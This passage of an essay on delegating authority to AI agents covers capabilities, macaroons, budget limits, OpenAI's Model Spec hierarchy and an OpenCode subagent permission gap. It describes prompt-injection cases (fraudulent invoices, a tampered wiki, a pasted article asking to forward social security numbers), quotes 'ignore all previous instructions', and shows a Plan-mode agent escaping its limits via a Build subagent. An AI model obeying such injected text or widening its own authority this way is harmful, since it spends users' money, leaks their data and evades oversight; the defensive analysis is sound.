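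Checking the caller's identity did not help, because the operating system correctly identified the compiler, and the compiler was entitled to write in that directory. Checking the customer's rights instead would have protected the billing file, but it would also have blocked the compiler from writing its statistics, since customers had no right to write to that file either. The correct decision depended on which of its two authorities the compiler was using for that write, and the compiler had no way to indicate this.

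Hardy considered having the compiler inspect the file name but rejected the idea, because customers often had good reasons to send output to another directory, and some people could legitimately write to the compiler's own directory. A list of forbidden files would need a new entry whenever someone added a sensitive file. He also observed that the code for debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare granted the licence. Widening a program's authority can therefore make its existing behaviour dangerous. For example, an assistant that follows suggestions in emails may be harmless until someone gives it access to a bank account.

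Tymshare first added an operation that let the compiler choose which authority to use. A request to open the billing file correctly failed when the compiler used the customer's authority. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and not all of these concerned files. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy problem. When a company's AI assistant pays a stranger's invoice because of instructions in the invoice, the bank has correctly identified the assistant, but the assistant has used the company's authority on the stranger's behalf.

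### Capabilities and macaroons

Hardy's solution was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object it names. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name. He cannot give it a capability for the billing file, because he does not have one. The compiler has its own capability for the statistics file. Each write uses one capability, which both identifies the file and authorises the write, so the compiler never uses the company's authority to write the customer's output.

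Capabilities help an AI agent less than they help a compiler, because a compiler's code determines which capability goes with which output, while an agent chooses by interpreting text. If an agent has a capability to pay any supplier, the text of a malicious invoice may lead it to use that capability. If the capability only allows it to pay invoice 17 into one particular account, the text can influence much less.

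Agents therefore need a way to make narrow tickets out of broad ones. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz et al., 2014) presents a token that any holder can narrow without contacting the service that issued it. A macaroon contains an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short string. Anyone who has the key can recompute the string, but nobody else can feasibly produce it or use it to recover the key.

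Suppose the company's payment service issues a macaroon to the lead agent, using a secret root key K that only the service knows. The signatures form a chain:

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "total at most €500")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "drafts only")

The service calculates s₀ and s₁, and gives the lead agent the identifier, the first caveat and s₁. To pass on the employee's limit, the lead agent adds the caveat "drafts only" and uses s₁ as the key to calculate s₂. It then gives the subagent the identifier, both caveats and s₂, but not s₁.

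Any holder can add a restriction using the current signature, but removing one would require the previous signature, which the holder does not have. To present a valid token without "drafts only", the subagent would need s₁, which it cannot calculate from s₂. If it deletes the caveat and leaves s₂ in place, the service recalculates the chain from K, gets s₁ and rejects the token because s₁ does not match s₂. Adding "total at most €800" would not raise the €500 limit, because every caveat must hold. The service also refuses a request if it cannot confirm that a caveat is true, so a restriction it does not understand blocks the payment.

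In the main example from Birgisson and colleagues, a web forum has a token for reading and writing blocks 100 to 500 in a storage service. The forum turns this into a token that lets one user read only block 235, from one network address and for a limited time.

A caveat can also require proof from a third party. The lead agent's token might require the company's approval system to confirm that a manager has signed. The approval system then issues a second macaroon as proof, which can expire within minutes. The service would refuse the payment without the manager's signature, but the signature doesn't expand the token's authority, because the original token already permitted payment on that condition.

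Only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it, because verification requires the root key, and anyone with that key could rewrite the caveats. A subagent therefore cannot check whether its own token is genuine, although Birgisson and colleagues outline a public-key version that removes this limitation. Anyone who steals a macaroon can use it, unless a caveat ties it to a particular user or device. López-Alt (2013), in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*, analysed the cryptography formally, but even sound cryptography cannot ensure that the lead agent adds the right caveats. The lead agent also still has s₁, so "drafts only" restricts only the subagent. For the employee's limit to cover both agents, some other part of the system has to take the broader token away from the lead agent.

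### When one grant is narrower than another

Software can enforce a rule that delegation only narrows authority if it can compare two grants. In a simplified version of Wei and Xiong's conditions, a grant consists of permissions P, a scope S of things it covers, a budget B, an expiry time T and a set of requirements R. A subagent's grant, marked with a prime, is no wider than the lead agent's if all of these hold:

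P′ ⊆ P, S′ ⊆ S, B′ ≤ B, T′ ≤ T, and R ⊆ R′

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". The condition on requirements runs the other way because extra requirements leave a subagent less freedom. Suppose the employee does want payments this time, and the lead agent considers two possible grants:

| | Lead agent | First subagent | Second subagent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | read, draft, pay | read, draft | read, pay |
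| Scope | 40 invoices | 3 of the 40 | 3 of the 40 |
| Budget | €500 | €0 | €300 |
| Expiry | Friday, 18:00 | Thursday, 18:00 | Thursday, 18:00 |
| Requirements | manager signs payments over €200 | same | none |

The first subagent's grant satisfies every condition. The second's fails because it no longer requires the manager's signature, even though it covers fewer invoices, less money and less time. In *Meroni*, the European Court of Justice objected to a delegation that dropped conditions in the same way. A grant with a smaller budget but a later expiry would also fail, because a tighter limit in one respect does not make up for a looser limit in another.

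If every delegation in a chain satisfies these conditions, and software checks every action against the relevant grant, no single subagent can do anything that the first grant did not permit. This holds for a chain of any length, because a part of a part is also a part of the whole.

Expiry times protect less well when agents work fast. If the company withdraws a grant but a token remains valid for another minute, a faster agent can do more damage in that minute. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes work by Parakhin that instead limits how many times a token can be used. This limit caps the number of unauthorised actions however fast the agent is, and in Parakhin's work it reduced them by a factor of 120.

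### Why budgets must be summed

These conditions do not catch the case in which two subagents each receive the full €500 and together spend €1,000. Each grant passes, because €500 is no more than €500 and the conditions compare only one subagent at a time with the lead agent. The system needs a further condition:

B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₙ ≤ B − (amount already spent)

The sum has to include whatever the lead agent keeps for itself.

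Dividing the money in advance can leave some of it unusable. If each subagent gets €250, neither can pay a €300 invoice, although the company has allowed enough for it. Both subagents can instead draw on one ledger, but if both see a balance of €500 before either pays, and each then pays €400, they overspend. Wei and Xiong therefore combine the check and the reservation into a single step that nothing can interrupt. Once the first subagent reserves €400, the second finds only €100 left.

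An agent that gets no response after sending a payment may send it again. In the design, each payment keeps the same identifier when it is retried, so the service can recognise the duplicate, and the ledger counts the payment as spent until someone finds out whether it went through. An agent could still divide one job into ten tasks and get €500 for each, so the company also needs a running total across tasks.

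Information is harder to limit in this way because using it doesn't reduce a balance. Two agents may each be allowed to read a different dataset, but a summary of both can reveal something that neither dataset contains. Tallam reports on an attack that split requests into subtasks that looked harmless but together broke security policy. It worked 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios. Surapani and colleagues list limiting such combinations as one of the main unsolved problems.

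### Programs that widen authority on purpose

Unix lets some programs run with more authority than the users who start them. Ordinary users need this to change their own passwords, because only the administrator may write to the file that stores them. The program for changing passwords has a special mark, called setuid, which makes it run with the authority of its owner, the administrator, whoever starts it. A user who runs it can change her own entry in a file she could not otherwise write to.

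Saltzer and Schroeder call the general arrangement a protected subsystem. Only certain programs can reach the data, and other programs can call those programs only at fixed points. To be safe, a setuid program must reliably identify the user and check that she may make the change she requests. It must not let her redirect its authority, for example by choosing which file it writes to, as happened when Tymshare lost its billing records. It should also give up the extra authority as soon as it finishes, and only its owner should be able to alter it.

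Some capability systems use rights amplification, in which holding two capabilities together permits something that neither permits alone. Suppose a subagent has a sealed reference to invoice 17, which it can pass on but not open. The payment service has the matching opener. When the subagent hands over the reference, the service opens it, pays the invoice and returns a receipt. This is safe only if the opener never leaves the service, nobody can forge a reference, and the service does not return the opened invoice. The service must also confirm that whoever presents a reference is allowed to request payment, or it becomes a confused deputy.

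Java, a programming language that let web browsers run small programs from strangers' websites, took a third approach. When a program asks for something sensitive, Java inspects the call stack, the list of functions that have called one another and not yet finished. Fournet and Gordon, in *Stack Inspection*, explain that the basic method allows only what every function on the list may do:

effective permission = permissions(caller 1) ∩ permissions(caller 2) ∩ … ∩ permissions(caller n)

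The symbol ∩ means "what all of them share". If a stranger's program is only allowed to draw on the screen, and it calls a trusted library that is also allowed to read files, the two together are only allowed to draw on the screen. This prevents the stranger from using the library as a confused deputy. The same rule would stop an employee who isn't allowed to see salary data from getting it through an AI assistant that is.

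The strict intersection also blocks useful work. A program without file access may need to draw text, which requires the library to read a font from a file. Java therefore lets trusted code vouch for an action, and the check then ignores the callers behind that code for that permission. *Securing Java* lists the four operations this requires as enabling, disabling, checking and reverting a privilege. *Understanding Java Stack Inspection*, by Wallach and Felten, shows that each decision corresponds to a proof in an established logic of access control, so the method does not depend on the details of Java. Vouching is safe if the library has the permission itself, vouches only for that action, and chooses the file without trusting the caller's input.

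According to Banerjee and Naumann's *History-based Access Control and Secure Information Flow*, stack inspection is useful for protecting trusted code from untrusted callers. But it also misses the influence of functions that have finished, which are no longer on the stack even if the program goes on to use their results. An invoice influences an AI agent in much the same way, because its text remains after the tool that fetched it has finished. History-based access control also takes into account code that ran earlier. Under such a scheme, an agent would lose its payment permission after reading a stranger's document. This is safe, but inconvenient if the agent's job is to pay invoices.

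In all three mechanisms, a caller can trigger an action that its own permissions don't allow, but it can't raise those permissions. Someone who already had the authority gave it to a program and decided in advance what callers could do with it. A small payment tool with fixed checks can be such a program. A language model is a poor choice because what callers can get it to do depends on how it interprets their text.

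### Whether a right will leak

Once some programs can widen authority, it is hard to predict who will end up with a given right. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether there is any way someone named O'Hara could access file X. Answering this means checking whether O'Hara has access now, whether he can change the list of people who do, whether he can change who may change that list, and so on.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no algorithm can answer questions of this kind for every system. They represented a system as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file or other object, and listed the rights in each cell. A command changes the table by adding or deleting rights, or by creating or destroying rows and columns, and it may first check whether certain rights are present. For example, one command lets Sam, who owns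 a file, give Joe the right to read it.

A right leaks when a command puts it in a cell of the table that did not contain it before. Sam leaks a right when he gives it to Joe, but this leak is harmless. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing Sam, and anyone else he trusts, from the table before asking whether the right could spread further.

The proof uses a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape and can carry out any computation. Harrison and colleagues built a protection system that imitates one. Each square of the tape becomes a row in the table, and an "own" right links each square to the next. Other rights record the symbol on each square and the machine's position and state. Each command reproduces one kind of step. When the machine moves past the end of the tape used so far, the command for that step adds a row. One right appears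 in the table only if the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will reach that state, so none can determine, for every protection system, whether a right will leak.

It can still be possible to prove that a particular system is safe. Restricting the commands can also make safety decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always determine whether a system is safe. Harrison and colleagues found such an algorithm for systems in which each command performs only one operation. This restriction rules out a command that creates a file and makes someone its owner, because that takes two operations. Safety is also decidable if no command can create anything, but deciding it may take an impractically long time. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, corrected errors in two of the supporting arguments,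 and the main results stand.

Narrower rules for passing rights can make it possible to decide whether a system is safe, meaning that no subject can gain a right it should not have. O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, recounts that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in 1976 whose safety can be decided in time proportional to its size. In 1988 Ravi Sandhu showed that safety is also decidable in a model where no chain of creation leads from one kind of subject back to the same kind, except that a subject may create others of its own kind if they receive no more rights than it has. An agent that starts copies of itself would fit this exception if it gave each copy narrower permissions than its own.

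If every delegation narrows the authority it passes on and the system sums the subagents' budgets, the first grant alone is enough to establish that the subagents cannot spend more than €500 in total. This limit holds only until someone issues a new grant that widens their authority. Finding out which subagent could end up with the payment tool still requires tracing who can pass it to whom.

### Why untrusted data should not decide whether to trust it

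Information-flow theory studies how data from one source can affect decisions elsewhere. In 1977 Kenneth Biba proposed that a program should not read data less trusted than itself or write to data more trusted than itself. A related property, noninterference, holds when untrusted inputs cannot influence trusted actions.

An assistant that processes strangers' invoices cannot follow Biba's rule strictly. Systems can instead label data with a trust level based on its source, and give every result the lowest level among its inputs. A summary that combines the employee's request with a stranger's invoice then gets the invoice's lower level. Before the system can use the summary in a trusted decision, someone has to raise that level, a step researchers call endorsement.

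Suppose a language model reads an invoice and then judges whether it is genuine. The judgment depends partly on the invoice's text, so it deserves no more trust than the invoice does. If the system accepts that judgment as grounds for endorsement, a stranger can pass the check by writing text that produces a "yes". The decision has to rest on something the stranger could not have written. In Wei and Xiong's model, endorsement requires authority, and the role a document may play depends on its source, not its contents.

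Checking the company's own records is better, but a fraudster could still copy the number of a genuine, approved invoice and change the bank account. The assistant would then look up the number and find an approval. The payment service should therefore take the amount and the account from the approved record, not from the invoice. The worst a stranger can then do is prompt the company to pay a debt it owes.

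Wei and Xiong prove, under stated assumptions, that untrusted data cannot add to the actions a grant permits, though it can still affect which permitted actions the agent takes. For example, a document that asks the agent to send a summary to Bob may succeed if the grant permits sending it to either Alice or Bob, but not if it permits sending it only to Alice. Similarly, if an agent has broad permission to spend up to €500, a fraudster could steal up to that amount even if the system enforces the limit perfectly.

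### Where a wider grant has to come from

Several 2026 designs apply these rules to AI agents. Surapani and colleagues propose keeping one record of who delegated authority to whom and another of where information came from, and checking both whenever an agent calls a tool. A €300 payment that the company allows may pass the first check but fail the second because the request came from a stranger's invoice. Tallam argues that delegation would still need controls if someone solved prompt injection completely, since honest agents can also hold outdated or excessive permissions.

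Checking an agent's authority need not add much delay. Tallam describes capability tokens for agents, designed by Prakash, that take 0.049 milliseconds to verify and stopped all 600 attacks in a test. Deployed systems are well behind these designs, however. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 survey of 7,973 online servers that offer tools to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. About 41% required no authentication, so they could not identify their callers.

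When a task needs more authority than it was granted, Wei and Xiong's system first looks for another plan that stays within the grant. If none exists, it presents the wider plan as an explicit request and names the new effect, such as disclosing receipts to an outside service. Irreversible effects, including payments, need fresh approval from a human. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* leaves such grants to an independent authority. Both designs are proposals, presented without measurements from a working deployment.

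The confused deputy and the problem of endorsement suggest three requirements for an independent approver. The approver must have the authority in question, must not be the agent that wants it, and must have a source of facts other than that agent. A finance manager who sees only the lead agent's summary of forty invoices doesn't meet the third requirement, and neither does a second AI model that reads the same summary.

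Suppose the manager checks the company's records and agrees to raise the limit to €800. The payment service has to issue a new macaroon, because no holder can change the €500 caveat in the old one. It must also cancel the old macaroon or count spending under both against the same budget, since an agent with two separate limits could spend €1,300.

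## What AI developers' published rules allow each level to change

A payment service that checks macaroons will refuse an unauthorized €800 payment even if the AI agent believes it is authorized to make it. AI developers also write rules and train the model to follow them. These rules shape what the model attempts, and they are the only protection where no outside mechanism checks its actions. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers around the world have begun to publish these rules in documents called model specs, with little independent guidance on how to write them.

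OpenAI released its first *Model Spec* in May 2024 and its eighth edition on 29 October 2026. The edition released on 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) details who may change what. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the newest edition with the previous one and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged, though OpenAI had rewritten several rules about actions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention no change to the ranking in the August edition. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, so it is evidence of what the company intends to permit, and experiments are needed to show how the models behave.

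### Six levels of authority

The October 2025 edition sorts instructions into six levels. OpenAI uses "developer" to mean the business that builds a product on its model, which is the company in the invoice example.

| Level | Where its instructions come from | Who can set them aside in a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Root | the Spec alone | nobody |
| System | the Spec and OpenAI's system messages | OpenAI |
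| Developer | the business's messages and some defaults in the Spec | OpenAI, and the business itself |
| User | the user's messages and some defaults in the Spec | OpenAI, the business, and the user herself |
| Guideline | the Spec alone | anyone above, explicitly or through context |
| No authority | tool results, quoted text, files, images and the model's own messages | nobody needs to, since they do not bind the model |

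Most root rules are prohibitions, such as the ban on helping anyone build biological weapons. Even OpenAI's own system messages cannot lift them. In one of OpenAI's examples, a system message puts the model into a "safety testing mode" and tells it to ignore all safety policies, but the model should still refuse a forbidden request.

This was a change from early 2025. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, pointed out that whoever held the top level of that edition, then called "platform", could change all the other rules. By October 2025, only the text of the Model Spec had top-level authority, and no party to a conversation could issue instructions at that level. To permit something that a root rule forbids, OpenAI has to write a new rule and train a model on it. The model should also ignore every edition except the one OpenAI trained it on, so a user cannot loosen a rule by pasting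 in a supposed update. The model does not have to work out whether a message really comes from OpenAI before refusing to break a root rule, because even a genuine message could not lift the rule.

Businesses cannot override root rules either. In another example, a business tells its library assistant to output any book in full. When a user asks for the full text of a children's book, the model should offer a summary instead, because a root rule protects copyright.

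The system level is for rules that differ between products or groups of users. For instance, OpenAI may set stricter rules for teenagers, and its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added principles for 13- to 17-year-olds. Neither the business nor the teenager can switch these off.

### Defaults that lower levels can unlock

Within its hard rules, OpenAI lets businesses and users change the model's defaults, including to make them more permissive. For example, the model normally avoids swearing, but a user who asks it to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts that guideline. OpenAI also promises that personalisation in its own consumer products will never override anything ranked above a guideline, which includes objectivity, a user-level default. A user's history might therefore lead ChatGPT to swear more, but should not make it less objective.

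Lower levels can change the defaults but not the list of what counts as a default. This is a limited version of a Henry VIII clause, which lets ministers amend Acts of Parliament through regulations.

A user can expand what the model does only within the limits the business has set. In an example from OpenAI, a business tells the model to tutor a ninth-grade student in maths by giving hints and never the full solution. The student tells the model to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem. The model should keep giving hints, although without the business's instruction it would have solved the problem for anyone who asked.

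### Text that starts with no authority

Under OpenAI's rules, tool results, quoted text, attached files, images and the model's own earlier messages cannot by themselves unlock even a guideline. The model should treat any instruction in them as information. These sources include the invoice marked "pre-approved, pay at once".

A model's own earlier messages should not count as permission. A business can insert messages written in the model's name into a conversation, so the model may not have written an earlier statement such as "I am authorised to pay". If it did, treating the statement as permission would let the model give itself authority by claiming to have it.

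A business or user can delegate authority to a source such as quoted text, and can limit that authority. OpenAI describes a shop whose assistant has no permission to offer free shipping. The shop quotes a customer's stated preferences and tells the model to use them for style only. The quoted text includes requests to end every reply with a thank-you and to grant any shipping discount the customer requests. The model should include the thank-you and refuse the free shipping, and OpenAI counts a failure to do either as a violation.

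Users sometimes delegate authority without saying so. A programmer who asks a coding assistant to add a feature, for example, usually expects it to follow the project's AGENTS file, which contains instructions for AI agents. OpenAI wants the model to ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task and to follow low-risk instructions that the user clearly intended it to follow. If the user might have intended an instruction but following it could cause serious side effects, the model should ask the user. In other cases, it should make its best guess and prominently tell the user what it assumed.

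Under OpenAI's rules, the model should also consider where text came from. It should trust an AGENTS file in the current project more than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and should not trust a random web page at all. Judging text by its source is sounder than judging it by its content, for the same reasons that apply to endorsement in computer security. But a programmer who downloads a stranger's project also gets the stranger's AGENTS file, in the place where the model expects to find the programmer's own.

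The boundary also depends on formatting. OpenAI urges businesses to mark untrusted text, because it may otherwise be extremely difficult for the model to distinguish a stranger's instructions from the business's own. Users rarely mark untrusted text. In one example, a user pastes an article about productivity into her message and asks for a summary. The article's last line is an instruction to search her email for social security numbers and forward them to an outside address. Because the line is in a user message, its format gives it a user's authority. OpenAI wants the model to infer that she pasted the line without noticing it, treat it as quoted text, and ask her about it.

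This scheme has a gap when one agent directs another. A message's authority depends on its role, and the application sets the role. OpenAI describes the user role as a place for input from users and a catch-all for other data. If a product delivers a lead agent's orders to a subagent as user messages, the subagent will give those orders a user's authority. It cannot then distinguish a human user's own instruction from the lead agent's account of it.

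### Arguments about what a higher rule means

A limit gives little protection if the people it binds can reinterpret it. OpenAI's Model Spec therefore forbids the model to let lower-level content influence how it interprets higher-level principles. This covers commands to ignore earlier instructions, moral appeals (such as claims that thousands of people will die unless the model complies), clever arguments that the Spec, properly understood, allows the request, and attempts to persuade the model to play a different character. The model should generally decline to debate such matters.

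This is stricter than the rule for American agencies. After *Loper Bright*, a judge may still find an agency's argument about its own powers persuasive, but a user's argument should carry no weight with the model, however good it is. The drawback is that a user who correctly explains that the model has misread a rule gets the same refusal as someone trying to trick it, and has to take the matter to OpenAI.

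The ban does not stop users from supplying facts, which can greatly widen what the assistant will help with. A shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for should get an answer, but someone who asks how to get away with shoplifting should not. A thief can pretend to be a shopkeeper, which OpenAI admits is not ideal, but it thinks withholding all knowledge that someone might misuse is impractical. The same tolerance would be much riskier for payments. "The director approved this invoice" is also a statement of fact, and an assistant that acted on it without checking would let anyone who typed it spend the company's money.

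One of OpenAI's examples is a harder case for these rules. A user tells the assistant that her IT department has posted new procedures on the company's internal wiki, and asks it to follow them for her team's accounts. An attacker has altered the page, which now mixes ordinary security advice with directions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator access. The assistant should point out these directions, explain that the page may be compromised, and ask her to confirm before it changes anything.

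The page has some authority here because the user explicitly delegated it. The ban on reinterpreting higher rules does not decide the case, since the page contains only instructions and no argument about those rules. If it had included a claim that the company's security policy "really" calls for removing two-factor authentication, the assistant would have to disregard that claim under the ban. As it is, the assistant has to decide how many of the page's instructions the user meant to adopt. She asked for new security protocols, and it is hard to believe she meant to give strangers control of the accounts. OpenAI separately tells the model to ask before taking actions with serious consequences when the source of an instruction is unclear, and mentions web pages that an attacker has corrupted since the user last looked.

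The wiki example is easier than real attacks are likely to be. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the 2026 edition have overdetermined answers and give little help with difficult cases, and this is one such example. A careful attacker would avoid asking for administrator access and might instead add a line telling staff to give a new "audit" account permission to read their mailboxes, which looks like something an IT department would want. The assistant would then have to judge whether to trust the page from text the attacker wrote.

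Asking the user is also a limited safeguard, because she believes the IT department wrote the page and may well confirm. Her answer would show that she wants the change, but not that the IT department asked for it or that she has the authority to open company accounts to outsiders. Checking with the department through another channel would be safer. Anyone who delegates authority to a page also delegates it to everyone who can edit that page, now or later, unless she limits the delegation to the version she has read.

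### The agreed scope of an agent's work

For longer tasks, OpenAI requires the user and the assistant to agree on a "scope of autonomy". The scope covers the sub-goals the assistant may pursue, the side effects the user accepts (money, time, and access to data), and the points at which the assistant must stop and ask. OpenAI suggests storing it as a structured record with fields for the permitted tools, limits on those tools, a deadline, and a maximum cost, plus free text for anything else. The platform can then check actions against the record, which makes the scope more like a computer security mechanism. Every scope also needs a timer, and when it runs out, the assistant stops until someone confirms a new scope.

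In OpenAI's example, a user asks the assistant to book a business trip to London through her saved travel account. Before booking anything, the assistant proposes return flights from San Francisco, three hotel nights near Canary Wharf, local transport, a 24-hour deadline and a budget of $4,000, a figure she never mentioned. She has to approve the budget, so she still grants the authority, but the assistant has drafted its terms. People tend to accept reasonable-looking defaults, so an agent that regularly proposed generous budgets would end up with wider authority than one that asked its users for a figure.

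A product's design can also set the scope of what an assistant may do. If a user has switched on automatic code changes in her editor, the assistant may edit the code she asks it to fix without getting her approval for each change.

Only the original user or developer can enlarge the scope, even when doing so would benefit the user, and this rule will sometimes cost money. For example, an early-payment discount might expire while the employee is at lunch, and an assistant with a "drafts only" scope would have to miss it. But an assistant that could make exceptions whenever they seemed beneficial would be judging its own authority, and a fraudster could get it to exceed its scope by inventing a discount.

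OpenAI's wording allows either the user or the developer to give approval, so on a literal reading the company could approve payments that the employee has excluded from this job. That is reasonable for the company's money, but the same reading would let the company open the employee's own mailbox, because the Spec ranks parties the same way regardless of whose property is at stake.

OpenAI is stricter about some kinds of action. It prohibits hacking, deception, acquiring resources, starting subagents and self-modification unless an applicable instruction explicitly authorises them. Shajari's scheme likewise treats a lack of permission as a prohibition. An employee who asks the assistant to "sort out these invoices" has therefore not allowed it to start a subagent, unless she or the company has explicitly authorised that elsewhere.

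If the assistant delegates, it must ensure that its subagents, any third parties it uses, and their subagents work under the same scope. They must also respect later changes, including orders to stop. This rule addresses authorization drift, because a lead agent that passed on "process these invoices" without "drafts only" would break it.

Requiring the same scope is weaker than requiring each handoff to narrow it. Suppose the employee has allowed payments of up to €500 and the lead agent needs a subagent to check the sums on three invoices. Under the same scope, the subagent may have the payment tool, all forty invoices and the full €500. If the scope must be narrowed to the task, the subagent gets only the three invoices and permission to read them. A malicious invoice that misleads the subagent may then lose the company €500 in the first case, but only produces a wrong sum in the second.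 OpenAI asks for scopes with as little breadth and access as possible, but it applies this to the agreement with the user and does not require the scope to be narrowed again at each handoff.

A practical argument for the looser rule is that a lead agent that restricts permissions too narrowly will keep getting requests to restore them, and some subagents need everything the lead agent has. Wei and Xiong's conditions also let a subagent's grant equal its parent's. But their system keeps a shared budget, while OpenAI does not specify whether subagents under one scope share a single maximum cost or may each spend up to it.

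It is also unclear how a model could *ensure* any of this. It can write the limits into its message to a subagent and ask a third party to respect them, but it cannot take away a login the third party already has.

### What OpenAI changed in October 2026

The newest edition reorganises the Spec around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports OpenAI's summary that OpenAI sets the boundaries, businesses direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Relying on judgment gives models more room to interpret what a user wants generously, and several of the new rules limit that room.

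According to Mowshowitz, under one new note the model may consider what a user would want on reflection and raise it with her, but must not treat its forecast of her decision as a decision she has made. An assistant that is 95% sure the employee will approve a payment still has to wait for her approval. Another note bars the model from getting around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. A lead agent that may not pay an invoice therefore may not ask a subagent to pay it.

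OpenAI also moved the rule on controlling side effects from the root level to the user level. Mowshowitz regretted this, though according to an AI model he consulted, it made no practical difference because users could already approve the side effects they wanted. On paper, however, users could previously permit only particular side effects, and now they can apparently also tell the model to disregard side effects in general.

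The rule's new wording partly makes up for this. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares the two 2026 editions, explains that the model needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that burden the user well beyond what her request implies, or that affect other people in ways that go beyond social norms. An instruction to "do whatever it takes" is explicit but not specific, so it should not be enough. How a user could give permission on behalf of other people remains unsettled. For example, an employee can accept a late fee for her company, but not for the supplier.

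A related rule, which stayed at the root level, requires the model to treat its side effects as real even if a task looks like a test or simulation, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise. This prevents an agent from gaining wider permissions just by reading in a document that its actions won't have real effects.

The largest addition is a root rule on human oversight. Authorised people may monitor, correct, pause, replace or shut down the model, and it must cooperate even when it is certain they are wrong. It may object through proper channels, but it may not conceal information or evade monitoring. Businesses and users cannot override OpenAI's root rules, so they cannot remove these oversight powers. For example, a user cannot authorise an agent to keep working after a legitimate order to stop.

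The edition also covers a user who once asked the assistant not to let her order sweets on impulse and now asks it to order a lava cake. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI considers it a mistake either to place the order at once or to refuse. The assistant should ask whether she wants to make an exception or would rather wait. A person can always undo a limit she has set for herself, but this user set hers against her later wishes, so a request alone does not show that she has reconsidered. The employee's "drafts only" restriction is usually different. If the employee set it because she had not yet checked the invoices, "go ahead and pay" means that she has now checked them, and asking again would only annoy her.

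### Whether unlocking deserves more caution than restricting

Anthropic ranks the parties in a similar order. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, it names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators (the businesses that build on Claude) and users. Anthropic sets the outer bounds, operators adjust Claude's behaviour within them, and users adjust it further within what the operator allows. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's document relies on rules of action, while Anthropic's relies on character and virtue. Anthropic does, however, want Claude to scrutinise requests to unlock behaviour more closely than requests to be more careful, a general principle that OpenAI's levels lack.

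OpenAI's case for letting people expand what a model may do starts with their freedom. In its March 2026 account of the Spec, OpenAI argues that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be deciding morality for everyone. It also notes that a model rarely has full information about a user's situation or the safeguards outside the conversation. For example, a nurse asking about overdoses may know exactly why she needs the answer, but the model can't find out. This lack of information is also a reason for caution, because the model can't confirm that she is a nurse.

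Needless questions reduce safety as well as trying users' patience. OpenAI warns that if an agent asks users to confirm trivial steps, they may get into the habit of approving everything. An employee who has already clicked "yes" on thirty-nine invoices in a morning will probably approve the fortieth even if it is fraudulent.

The best reason for treating restrictions more leniently is that the assistant often does not need to verify them. Suppose a message in the employee's chat claims to come from the finance department and lowers the payment limit to €200. The employee could have asked for that herself, so the assistant can comply without finding out who wrote it. If the message raises the limit to €800, its origin matters because the employee has no authority to raise it. A wrongly delayed payment is also usually easier to correct than a wrongly sent one.

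This argument assumes that restrictions are harmless, but some are not. A competitor who could get the assistant to stop paying a key supplier might do more damage than a thief who could make it spend €500. Restrictions can also keep users from learning things they need to know. In one case, where local law requires a model to leave something out, OpenAI requires the model to tell the user what kind of information it removed and why. For restrictions by businesses, OpenAI relies mainly on competition, expecting overly restrictive products to lose customers. That won't help an employee who has to use the assistant her company bought.

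The consequences of a change are a better guide than whether it expands or restricts what the system may do. Letting an assistant talk like a pirate puts nobody at risk, and questioning the request would only annoy the user. For actions in the outside world, expanding permissions usually does add risk, because permission to pay, delete or disclose makes lasting damage possible. OpenAI's rules come close to this position without stating it. Context alone can change the model's tone, but the model needs explicit authorisation to start a subagent.

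The hardest requests remove a check without permitting any new action. An employee who tells the assistant to "stop asking me about every invoice" is updating the agreed scope, which OpenAI's rules allow. This saves her time, but it also removes the last point at which a person might notice a fraud. An assistant could reasonably stop asking about drafts, which she can correct later, and ask whether she meant to include payments.

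## How deployed agent products compute a subagent's permissions

Under OpenAI's rules, a lead agent should keep its subagents within the scope the user agreed to. In deployed products, ordinary software sets a subagent's permissions, which are sometimes broader than the lead agent's.

OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, has a Plan mode for working out changes before making them. In this mode, the lead agent may not edit ordinary project files with OpenCode's editing tool, but it can start a subagent with the preset for Build, the normal working mode, and that subagent can edit them. OpenCode does not advertise Build as a subagent for Plan mode. *AuthorityLens* found this route by inspecting the code as it stood in August 2026.

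No setting changes when the subagent starts. The session is still in Plan mode, and the lead agent still cannot use the editing tool. The new authority comes from the way OpenCode calculates a subagent's permissions, which differs from strict narrowing:

OpenCode: subagent's permissions = its preset − a few workflow permissions

Strict narrowing: subagent's permissions = its preset ∩ the lead agent's permissions

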